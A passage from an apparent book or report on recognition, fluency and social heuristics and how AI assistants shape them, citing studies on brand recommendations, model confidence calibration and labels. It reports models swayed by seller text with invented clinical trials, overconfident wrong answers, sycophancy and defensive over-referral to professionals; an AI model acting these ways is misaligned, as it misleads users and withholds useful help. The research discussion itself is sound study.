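With N = 100, n = 50, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this works out as follows:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Chance of being right | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name recognised | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Neither recognised | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| Both recognised | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | | 3,347.5 (68%) |

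Someone who recognises all 100 names can never use the heuristic, so she relies on her other knowledge for every pair and scores 60%. Goldstein and Gigerenzer prove that this less-is-more effect occurs whenever a is greater than b, provided neither changes with the number of names a person recognises.

The advantage depends entirely on the mediator. If recognition is unrelated to the criterion, a is 0.5, and the person who knows 50 names gets only 1,250 of the 2,500 pairs in the first row right. Her overall accuracy drops to about 52%, below that of the person who knows every name. She may not notice the drop, because the names feel just as familiar as before.

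Real less-is-more effects are small. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the largest American and German cities, the students scored 71.1% on the American cities and 71.4% on the German ones. It is remarkable that they did no worse on the German cities, but a difference of 0.3 percentage points is hardly evidence that they did better.

In *Recognition-based inference* (2010), Pachur looked for a less-is-more effect in ten data sets on subjects such as hockey players, islands and company profits. Recognition validity was on average higher than knowledge validity in all ten, so the simple formula predicts the effect in each, but only some hinted at it. This is partly because the predicted effect is small. With a recognition validity of 0.8 and a knowledge validity of 0.7, recognising the optimal number of items improves accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points over recognising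 all of them, a difference that noisy data can easily hide.

Pachur's main explanation is that people who recognise more names usually know more about them too, so b rises with n. In computer simulations, even a weak link of this kind made the effect smaller and rarer. In forecasts for the 2004 European football championship, the people who had heard of all or nearly all the teams predicted best. An assistant therefore rarely has a good reason to keep names from a user, but giving her names without knowledge is dangerous because it raises n without raising b.

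### Whether people ignore everything else

Goldstein and Gigerenzer proposed that when people recognise only one of two options, they not only favour it but ignore all other cues. To test this, they taught 21 students that German cities with a top-division football team are larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. The students then had to choose which of two cities was larger, one they recognised but knew to have no team or one they had never heard of. Based on what they had just learned, the unknown city was more likely to be larger. They chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases, or 92%.

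Critics replied that these choices do not show how the students made them. People often know other things about a familiar city that suggest it is large, and they may choose it for those reasons. Some choices are also guesses that happen to match the heuristic. In Pohl's example, a person picks the recognised object 70% of the time. If the other 30% of choices were guesses, about as many guesses must have picked the recognised object, which leaves only 40% for the heuristic. Pohl and two colleagues built a statistical model to separate these cases and found that people used the heuristic often, but clearly less often than the raw percentages suggest.

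Gigerenzer and Goldstein answered that averages hide differences between people. In an experiment by Richter and Späth, Germans chose a recognised American city 98% of the time when they had learned that it had an international airport, and 82% when they had learned that it had none. Most participants chose the recognised city almost every time even when it had no airport, while a minority guessed or did something else. The averages alone make it look as if people weigh the airport against recognition.

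They also clarified when the heuristic should apply. Recognition must be a substantially valid cue, and the person must be working from memory, not from a table of facts, and must know the names from ordinary life, not from the experiment. They added that people first judge whether recognition is a sensible guide to the question. Most people have heard of Chernobyl, for example, because of the nuclear accident, not its size. In one of Pohl's experiments, people chose the Swiss city they recognised in 89% of pairs when asked which had more inhabitants, but in only 54% when asked which lay farther from the middle of Switzerland. Pohl objects that the heuristic is no longer a shortcut if people first search their memory for reasons not to use it.

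This is a good objection to the heuristic as an account of how people think, but it matters less to a designer, who mainly needs to know whether new facts will change a user's mind. In a chat, the assistant can supply facts about both options, including the one the user has never heard of, so the original theory does not cover the case. Thoma and Williams (2013), in *The devil you know*, tested a closer case. They showed 62 people pairs of laptops, cameras and other products, one from a famous brand and one from an obscure brand, each with a star rating. People chose the famous brand 84% of the time when it had five stars and the obscure one had one, 79% when both had three, and 65% when the famous brand had one star and the obscure one had five.

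The ratings therefore made a difference, but a smaller one than a four-star gap might suggest. The participants were not spending their own money, and the instructions described the stars as a measure of popularity, not quality, so real buyers might pay more attention to the ratings. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* (2014) explains that a buyer who looks only at the name and a buyer who also reads the stars but gives the name more weight would make the same choices in all of these pairs. An assistant could not tell the two apart by their purchases, and a better rating for the obscure brand would not change either buyer's choice.

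A familiar name can change how people judge a product even when they have just tried it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a study by Hoyer and Brown in which people tasted three jars of identical peanut butter, one with a well-known label and two with unknown ones. People chose the jar with the well-known label 75% of the time.

### The assistant as mediator

A user who asks an assistant for dishwasher brands learns names from it, as earlier buyers learned them from newspapers, advertisements and neighbours. The assistant can make every name familiar, so that the user can no longer choose between them by recognition. It can also make some names familiar for reasons unrelated to quality.

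The formula gives the loss in accuracy from either. Suppose an assistant talks to the person who knows 50 of 100 names and scores 68%. If it mentions the other 50 over a year and she learns nothing else about them, her score drops to 60%. The assistant can prevent this by telling her something useful about each brand, but the facts would have to raise her knowledge validity from 0.6 to about 0.68 to make up for the loss. If it instead mentions 25 of the unfamiliar names, picked without regard to quality, and she forgets where she came across them, her recognition validity falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and her score falls to 63%.

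Goldstein and Gigerenzer produced a loss like this in an experiment. Sixteen residents of Munich judged which of two American cities was larger, in four sessions about a week apart. By the last session, they had begun to treat names that were new to them at the start like names they knew from outside the experiment, simply because they had seen them a few times. When one of these names appeared beside a completely new one, participants judged it the larger city 74% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first session fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The preference for repeated names was strong, but the drop in accuracy only just reached statistical significance.

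An assistant's effect on recognition therefore depends on which names it mentions. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They repeated each request 40 times per model, with web search off. The same five drill brands, including DeWalt and Makita, appeared in every drill list. Craftsman and Black+Decker drills never appeared, nor did L.L.Bean jackets or coffee makers from Braun and Philips.

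Popularity, which Malthouse and colleagues measured with a brand survey by the market research company Kantar, explained little of this. Disney's cruise line scored well in the survey but almost never came up in the lists, while Viking scored much lower and came up often. The best predictor of a brand's prominence was how often people searched for it on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Once the researchers took these into account, advertising spending, news coverage and Wikipedia views added little.

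These are correlations across 82 brands, and the researchers do not claim that searches cause recommendations. But they suggest that the models reflect public attention, which is an uncertain sign of quality. People look up a dishwasher brand because a friend praised it, but also because their own machine has leaked. The ecological correlation between a city's newspaper mentions and its size was about 0.7. The equivalent for an assistant would be the correlation between how often it names a brand and how well that brand's products perform. Malthouse and colleagues did not measure performance, so their results cannot show whether the missing brands deserved to be recommended.

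According to Pachur, a mediator commits a "miss" when it neglects an object that is high on the criterion, and a "false alarm" when it gives a lot of attention to one that is low. An assistant may commit a miss even when the model has the relevant knowledge. When Malthouse and colleagues described a buyer's needs, such as a weekend hobbyist's, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. A user who explains what she needs will therefore hear of more suitable brands than one who asks only for "a drill", but she may not hear of them all.

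Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can also give each reader different names. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) added a description of the buyer to requests such as "best CRM software" (software for keeping track of customers). The overlap between two lists of recommendations (the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.12 to 0.20 lower when the descriptions differed than when they were the same. The researchers work at Unusual, a vendor in this market. Different buyers may well need different software, but the names a user comes to know will then partly reflect the model's assumptions about her.

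### Text written to influence the model

The models themselves favour well-known names when the options are otherwise the same. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

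A small advantage was enough to change this. In comparisons between a real and an invented brand, the models chose the invented one half the time when its rating was only 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. Thoma and Williams's participants mostly kept to the famous brand even when it was four stars behind. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the models abandoned a known brand far more readily than those people did. Switching for such a small difference in rating isn't always wise, because the difference may be due to chance unless both products have a great many reviews.

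Sellers can also take advantage of it. Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added marketing text to the invented brand's description. The invented brand won about 4% of comparisons without the text and 73% with an invented claim of clinical evidence, such as a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. The clinical claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars and cost nothing to write. The brand won 51% of comparisons with invented customer testimonials, but only 12% with warnings that stock was running out. The models differed a good deal. When Chu and Hou made the clinical claims more aggressive, the invented brand's success rate rose from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini but fell from 55% to 9% with Claude Sonnet.

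Generative engine optimisation is marketers' term for writing text to win recommendations from language models. OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, but a place in the answer itself may be worth more to a seller. Chu and Hou also tested what happens when several sellers use such text at once. When one of the nine invented brands used clinical claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine used them, it recovered to 94%, because the claims no longer set any brand apart. Invented brands that made no such claims while others did received no recommendations. Each seller therefore has a reason to make the claims, even though sellers gain almost nothing once they all do.

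A user who buys the first brand the assistant names could therefore get a product that was named first because of a made-up trial. If she remembers only the name, the false claim may influence her again when she sees the brand in a shop. An assistant can reduce this risk by looking for the trial before repeating the claim and by ignoring evidence it can trace only to the seller.

### What users do with the names

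Chu and Hou, and Malthouse and colleagues, tested models rather than users. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After an assistant recommended a brand that the user had shown no recent sign of using, the share of users who searched for the brand on Google rose by 4.3 percentage points over a matched baseline. The share who visited its website rose by 2.4 points, and the share who visited its pages at online shops rose by 1.0 point.

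Iannelli and Ai work at Scrunch AI, another vendor with an interest in showing that recommendations matter, but they took care not to overstate the effect. They separated recommendations from passing mentions, such as "your Netflix download", which often concern products the user already has. Passing mentions had a much weaker effect. The recommended brand also gained far more than brands of the same kind that the answer left out, so general interest in the product cannot explain the whole increase.

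Their results show that people go on to look up names that an assistant mentions. Data on searches and visits cannot show whether people later trust a brand merely because they have heard of it, as the participants in Munich did with cities. To test this, researchers would have to ask users some weeks later which brands they recognise, where they think they know them from, and which they would buy.

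When a buyer says she will take the dishwasher brand she has heard of, an assistant can consider what made the brand famous. If it is known for televisions and has only just started making dishwashers, its fame is little evidence of how long the machine will last. If the assistant has a record of recommending the brand to her in March, it can tell her that this may be why the name sounds familiar. When it introduces brands new to her, it can give the repair rate with each name, so that she has more than the name to remember.

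## Taking fluent and confident text as a sign of truth

When the dishwasher buyer has heard of both brands, she cannot use recognition to choose between them, but one name may still come to mind sooner. If she takes that as a point in its favour, she is relying on retrieval fluency, the speed with which a person recalls a name. If she then asks an assistant how long the machine will last and believes its four paragraphs because they read so well, she is relying on processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a text or other stimulus. Her speed in recalling a name depends on years of hearing and reading it in newspapers, in advertisements and from neighbours, but the ease of reading a paragraph depends largely on whoever wrote it, so in a chat it is an assistant-supplied cue.

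### Names that come to mind quickly

Someone using the fluency heuristic compares two objects she recognises and infers that the one whose name she retrieves faster ranks higher on the criterion she is judging. In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) argue that this can work for the same reason as the recognition heuristic, since people also retrieve a name faster when they have met it often.

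In the first of their four experiments, 160 students in Basel saw names one at a time and pressed a key to show whether they had heard of each. The researchers then compared pairs of recognised names whose response times differed by at least 100 milliseconds, about the smallest gap people notice. The US city recognised faster was the larger one in 66% of pairs. The figure was 58% for both the revenue of German companies and the record sales of musicians. Whether people recognised a name at all was a better guide than how fast they recognised it in all five topics tested, probably because most recognised names have had a fair amount of coverage and so differ less from each other.

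A second experiment showed that people can usually tell which of two names they recognised faster. In the third, students chose the name they had recognised faster in 74% of city pairs, 63% of company pairs and 68% of musician pairs, compared with the 59%, 53% and 52% expected by chance. But people also tend to know more about names they recall quickly, and may have chosen them for that reason.

The fourth experiment therefore manipulated fluency directly. Fifty students judged whether each city name on a list had an even or odd number of syllables. Shortly afterwards, they compared these cities with similar ones that had not been on the list, and picked the listed city as larger in 55% of pairs. The effect is small, but so was the exposure, and counting syllables has nothing to do with population. Fluency, like recognition, can therefore be high "for the wrong reasons", as Hertwig and colleagues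 warn.

### Text that is easy to read

People rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. Lynn Hasher and colleagues reported this truth effect in 1977. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people also judged statements true more often when the text's colour made them easy to read against the background.

Trusting a familiar statement is often sensible. If several people independently tell a user which country a town is in, they are more likely to agree on the right country than on any particular wrong one. But when an assistant makes a claim in its opening line and repeats it in a bullet point and a closing summary, the repetitions add no evidence that the claim is true, because they aren't independent.

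Polished prose also used to be an imperfect sign of a competent writer, because articulate, well-organised writing took education and editing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with costly signalling, the theory from economics and biology that a signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Language models now let people produce such writing with almost no effort.

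The loss is easy to work out with invented numbers. Take 100 experts and 100 non-experts who each write one text about dishwashers:

| Experts who write polished text | Non-experts who write polished text | Chance that a polished text is by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| 95 | 80 | 95 / 175 = 54% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 / 200 = 50% |

In the last row, polish gives the reader no evidence about whether the writer is an expert. If only one writer in ten is an expert, the chance that a polished text came from one falls from 31% to 10%, which is what it was before she read the text. The experts know as much as ever and the texts feel just as convincing, but polish no longer distinguishes experts because everyone else's writing is now polished too.

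The table compares texts by different people. Polish is an even weaker sign of truth when she compares answers from a single assistant, because the assistant writes its wrong answers in the same style as its right ones.

### Fabricated summaries and an evidence display

Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers can recognize polished fabrications. They prepared six academic summaries on silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and some invented. One fabrication traced silk production to a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. The fabrications matched the accurate summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. Each of 81 participants, none an expert on the topics, rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

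Some summaries came as plain text and some under a "Made with AI" banner. Others had a sidebar that listed sources and showed the number of supported claims, such as "5/5".

| What participants saw | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

With text only, the difference was well within chance. One participant explained that the summaries "sound believable and well written".

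The gap of 4.15 points is large, but the researchers set the display by hand, giving full marks to every true summary and none to any fabricated one. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a perfect indicator, and Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

The text-only result also has a weakness. Its fabricated summaries were about silk and matcha, while the true one was about quantum computing, which lay readers may find less believable whatever the text says. The participants plainly did not see through the fabrications, but they might do better if the true and false texts were on the same topic.

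Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic version of the display. It splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each, and weights the sources it finds by their reputation and by how closely they match the claim. It also has the model answer the same question five times. The score is, in simplified form,

score = consistency × tanh(support / 5)

where consistency is the share of pairs among the five answers that do not contradict each other, and support adds up the weighted sources, with extra credit when several back the same claim. The tanh function keeps the result below 1 and makes each further source count for less once there are many.

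They tested the automatic score on 200 answers, 41 of them false. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.535, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Support alone had an AUC of 0.47, because many web pages repeat popular misconceptions. Consistency alone did best, at 0.60, but it cannot detect a mistake that a model makes every time.

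So people would make good use of an accurate display, but this one was not accurate enough to give them. The experiment did not test a display that wrongly marked a fabrication as reliable. Because the correct display changed people's ratings so much, a wrong one could easily do more harm than plain text.

### How users read confidence, length and explanations

Most assistants don't display evidence for their answers, so users go by the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' trust in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to each answer being right, which users never see. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. These models are old now, but the results are mainly about readers.

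The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The ordinary explanations conveyed little of this information, and participants who read them reached AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. These participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were.

In a further experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the answers' length. Participants' trust closely followed the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). A person who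 can talk at length about a subject probably knows something about it, but a language model can produce long text about anything.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their "readers" were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with or without a written explanation of the forecast. Across five experiments, explanations never made the judgments more accurate, though they raised the models' confidence ratings. A control with placebo text suggested that the mere presence of text caused this increase. When the inputs to a forecast were abnormal, explanations seemed to make the models less likely to flag it as unreliable. The increase in confidence was not uniform. In the first experiment, adding an explanation to the figures it described raised confidence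 only from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which may be chance. The results are a reason to run the same tests on people, but they don't show that people would respond the same way.

The effect of confident wording also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants hard geography questions and only the opening of an assistant's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. In a separate test on exam questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

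Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a user would rely on a wrong but confident answer, which gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions. When little is at stake, it is also not foolish to rely on an answer that is right 85% of the time. The more serious problem is that confident wording was such a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. Two Llama models were no more accurate, so a user who trusted their "definitely" over their "I think" was following a cue with no validity.

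GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but this did not protect its users from relying on it too much, because they gave less weight to a hedge in Japanese than to its English equivalent. An assistant therefore cannot convey the same doubt by translating its hedges word for word. Leaving hedges out is not neutral either. Earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely even more on a plain, unqualified answer than on an emphatic one.

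### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

A model's wording can be a reliable cue to accuracy only if the model has a reliable estimate of its accuracy to express. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful, because a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user cannot tell from its confidence which answers to check.

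In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was close. They put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was about 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 81%, when it was 92%. Models that reason at length before answering adjusted their confidence to the difficulty much better than the others.

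By 2026, the best models had improved a good deal, but not on every kind of question. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test.

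A model that scores well on one test may not score well on another. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that on chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time and stated 83.8% confidence on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done just as well on ConfidenceBench, was among the models that claimed 99% to 100% confidence while getting between 56% and 72% of the chemistry questions right. Part of the contrast arises because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The choice of questions may also contribute, since a quarter of those in ConfidenceBench are obviously unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. It is easier to report doubt on such questions than in chemistry, where a wrong answer can look right.

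Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it put every answer in the top confidence band, with an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were correct. Fable 5's answers in the same band had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 95% were correct. With irrelevant documents mixed in, Fable 5 became mildly overconfident, with an average confidence of 93.5% and 89% of answers correct. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller. Confident wrong answers were still common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

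Confidence can be informative even on questions that nobody has answered. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its advance estimates predicted, with an AUC of 0.71, which attempts would succeed. The estimates are far from reliable, but they would help a mathematician decide which problem to give the model first.

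Part of the remaining overconfidence comes from how developers test and train models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points.

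They also found that the tuned models were 16 to 27 points less confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the user's rather than the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. Before an assistant shows an answer, its software can present that answer to the model as if the user had proposed it and ask how likely it is to be right.

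### Whether fluency could become a good cue again

Someone could reply that this problem is temporary, because once assistants are accurate enough, most fluent text will be true and the buyer's habit of trusting it will work well again.

If she believes every answer from an assistant that is right about kitchen appliances 97% of the time, she will be misled three times in a hundred, which is probably better than she would manage by reading reviews for an evening. But her reason to trust it is then its record, because its prose is as smooth in the three wrong answers as in the others. If the pattern Michael and colleagues found persists, those three will tend to be hard questions on which the model is overconfident. She also reads text from many other writers, and a seller can use even the most accurate assistant to polish a false claim, as Chu and Hou's experiment with invented clinical trials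 suggests.

A better reply is that an assistant's wording could come to match its confidence. "I'm sure" and "I'm guessing" would then be informative, and users could keep interpreting them as they do with people. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this using ratings they had already collected. They kept only those where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In this subset, participants' trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

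But their own answers did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they disagreed with the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Honest doubt is useful to someone who can act on it, for instance by opening the manual or calling a repair shop, but these participants had only their own knowledge to rely on.

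An assistant can write "I'm certain" as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, so costly signalling can't keep its wording honest. Scoring its stated confidence can. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.21, and if it reports 98%, the score worsens to 0.29. Training and testing on such a score rewards the model for reporting its real estimate, which right-or-wrong scoring does not. Training on users' ratings can have the opposite effect by rewarding confident answers if users prefer them. Developers therefore need to remeasure how well "I'm sure" predicts a correct answer for each new version, in each language, and on both hard and easy questions.

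### An honest cue instead of a warning

The usual safeguard is a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes. This warning appears beneath every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help the user decide which ones to doubt. The "Made with AI" banner in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did somewhat better than plain text, but the gap it produced was well under half that of the evidence display. One participant described it as "a warning vs being informative". Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which labels of this kind made people doubt true news headlines too.

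People will keep judging an assistant's confidence by its wording, and they do this well when the wording is honest. An assistant helps them more by making that cue reliable than by telling them to ignore it. Answers it gives with "I'm sure" should be right nearly every time, and answers with little support should be short, because readers take length as a sign of knowledge.

One level of confidence for a whole answer is often too coarse. While preparing the paper, Sánchez asked Fable 5 about the experiment and got accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. This is a single case, but it shows why doubt belongs next to the claim it concerns. Evidence belongs there too. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which a model can attach to anything, from a "receipt", a passage that the reader can open to check that it supports the claim. The passage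 matters more than the source's name because the name alone may impress people.

The assistant could give the buyer two sentences instead of four smooth paragraphs. The first would say, with a link to the page, that a consumer survey found the previous model usually lasted about ten years. The second would say that the assistant found no repair data for the model she is looking at, so ten years is only a guess for that one.

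## Trusting an adviser, following the majority, and taking agreement as confirmation

The dishwasher buyer may not want even two sentences of evidence. She could ask the assistant which machine to buy and do as it says, find out what most people recommend, or pick a machine herself and ask the assistant whether it is a good choice. Each is a social heuristic, a simple rule that uses what others do or advise as its cue. People use these rules when they choose the restaurant with the longer queue or follow their doctor's advice, and they often do well because others know things they don't.

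### When an expert deserves trust

Following an expert's advice works if the expert knows the subject and wants what the client wants. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) sets a similar standard for officials and doctors who "nudge" people, or steer them towards a choice without forbidding the others. They must understand the scientific evidence, have no conflicting interests, and not decide defensively by recommending a second-best option to protect themselves from blame. A patient who follows her doctor's advice relies on the doctor meeting the same conditions.

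Gigerenzer argues that medicine often fails to meet them. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common, 93% admitted to practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans. The figure is probably lower in other specialties. Among 250 Swiss doctors, about 40% said they ordered tests for legal reasons. Between 70% and 80% of US primary care doctors misunderstood what survival rates show about cancer screening.

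Gigerenzer and Kolpatzik (2017), in *Authors' reply to Workman*, describe a case where all three problems occur together. US health authorities recommend against screening for ovarian cancer because it saves no lives and produces many false alarms, but 28% of US doctors said they did not follow this advice. In Germany, an estimated 10,000 or more women lost healthy ovaries in 2014 because of this screening. A doctor may order the test from fear of a lawsuit, for the income or from ignorance, and an outsider can seldom tell which. Gigerenzer and Kolpatzik say ignorance can act as a "moral blindfold", since a doctor who doesn't know the evidence can sincerely believe that the test helps.

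Gigerenzer chose these examples to argue against steering people, so they don't show how often doctors' advice is good. Someone with chest pain should still trust a doctor over her own guess, but she can protect herself from bad advice by learning the main facts first. In *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017) asked 897 people in Germany whether they would attend a cancer screening. Half read a text modelled on real leaflets, which gave only the benefits, as a relative risk (20% fewer deaths). The other half read about benefits and harms in absolute numbers (four deaths per 1,000 people instead of five).

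The participants then imagined that their own doctor advised for or against the test, mentioning only its benefits or only its harms and giving no numbers. Among those whose first choice differed from the doctor's advice, 33% of the leaflet group switched to follow it, compared with 16% of the group with full information. The choice was hypothetical and all of the doctors' advice was one-sided, so the experiment can't show whether the facts would also make people resist good advice. But an assistant that gives a patient the numbers on benefits and harms before her appointment would probably make it safer for her to trust her doctor.

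### The interests behind an assistant

The same conditions apply when the assistant is the adviser. Its competence varies by subject, and its stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate how competent it is. It can also give defensive advice. If it answers every question about a rash or a rental contract by recommending a professional, it protects its developer from blame but leaves the user no better informed.

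Advertising creates a conflict of interest. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT with US users of the free version and the low-cost Go plan. Chu and Hou report that OpenAI says it generates answers independently of the advertisements. The label helps the buyer discount the advertisement, but she has to trust that the answer is independent, because she sees only one answer and can't know what it would have been without the advertiser's money. An auditor could check by asking the same question about dishwashers many times, before and after a manufacturer starts to advertise.

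A developer can have a conflict of interest even without advertisers, because it earns more if users come back, and users may come back more readily to an assistant that tells them what they want to hear.

### Human and AI labels

Some people hope that an "AI" label will make readers more careful. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affect judgments of faulty arguments. In the study, 505 people in the United States read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one of these, the writer argued that people in Nepal should stay afraid of snakes because this fear had saved lives for so long. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label, and rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5. Whatever the label, people had written all of the comments with AI assistance.

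| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label, so participants who believed a person had done most of the writing saw much less difference between good and bad arguments. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less. Readers were no stricter with the "AI" label than with no label. Three language models that rated the same comments gave nearly the same scores under every label.

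An assistant that introduces an argument with "many engineers say" might therefore make a reader less likely to notice a flaw in it, though Nahar and colleagues did not test such phrases.

Labels had a different effect in an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Those who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups' views of the quarrel equally. Perhaps the label mattered less here because the reply was about the reader's own conduct, while Nahar's participants were looking for flaws in strangers' arguments. An AI label did not make readers scrutinise a text more in either experiment.

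### Counting sources that are not independent

Someone who follows the majority does what most people do or recommend. This works well when the sources are right more often than not and reach their views independently. Suppose that the buyer consults five sources about which of two machines will last longer, and that each is right 70% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

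0.309 (three right) + 0.360 (four right) + 0.168 (all five right) = 0.837

or about 84%. If all five repeat one model's answer, she has really consulted one source, and the figure is 70%.

| Sources that repeat the same model's answer | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Two of the five | 78% |
| Three or more | 70% |

Three copies are enough to remove the whole benefit, because they outvote the other two sources every time. Copying also makes the result look more certain than it is. Five independent sources all agree only about 17% of the time, but when they do, they are right 99% of the time. Five copies always agree, though they are right only 70% of the time. Even with independent sources, following the majority can reduce accuracy. If each source is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority is right only 32% of the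 time.

People followed majorities of uncertain reliability long before chat assistants existed. Gigerenzer describes a way to promote monthly breast self-examination by telling women that most others their age do it. Randomised trials found no evidence that self-examination reduces deaths from breast cancer, but some evidence that it leads to unnecessary biopsies. If most of those women examine themselves because of the same health campaign, their number adds no evidence beyond the campaign's own.

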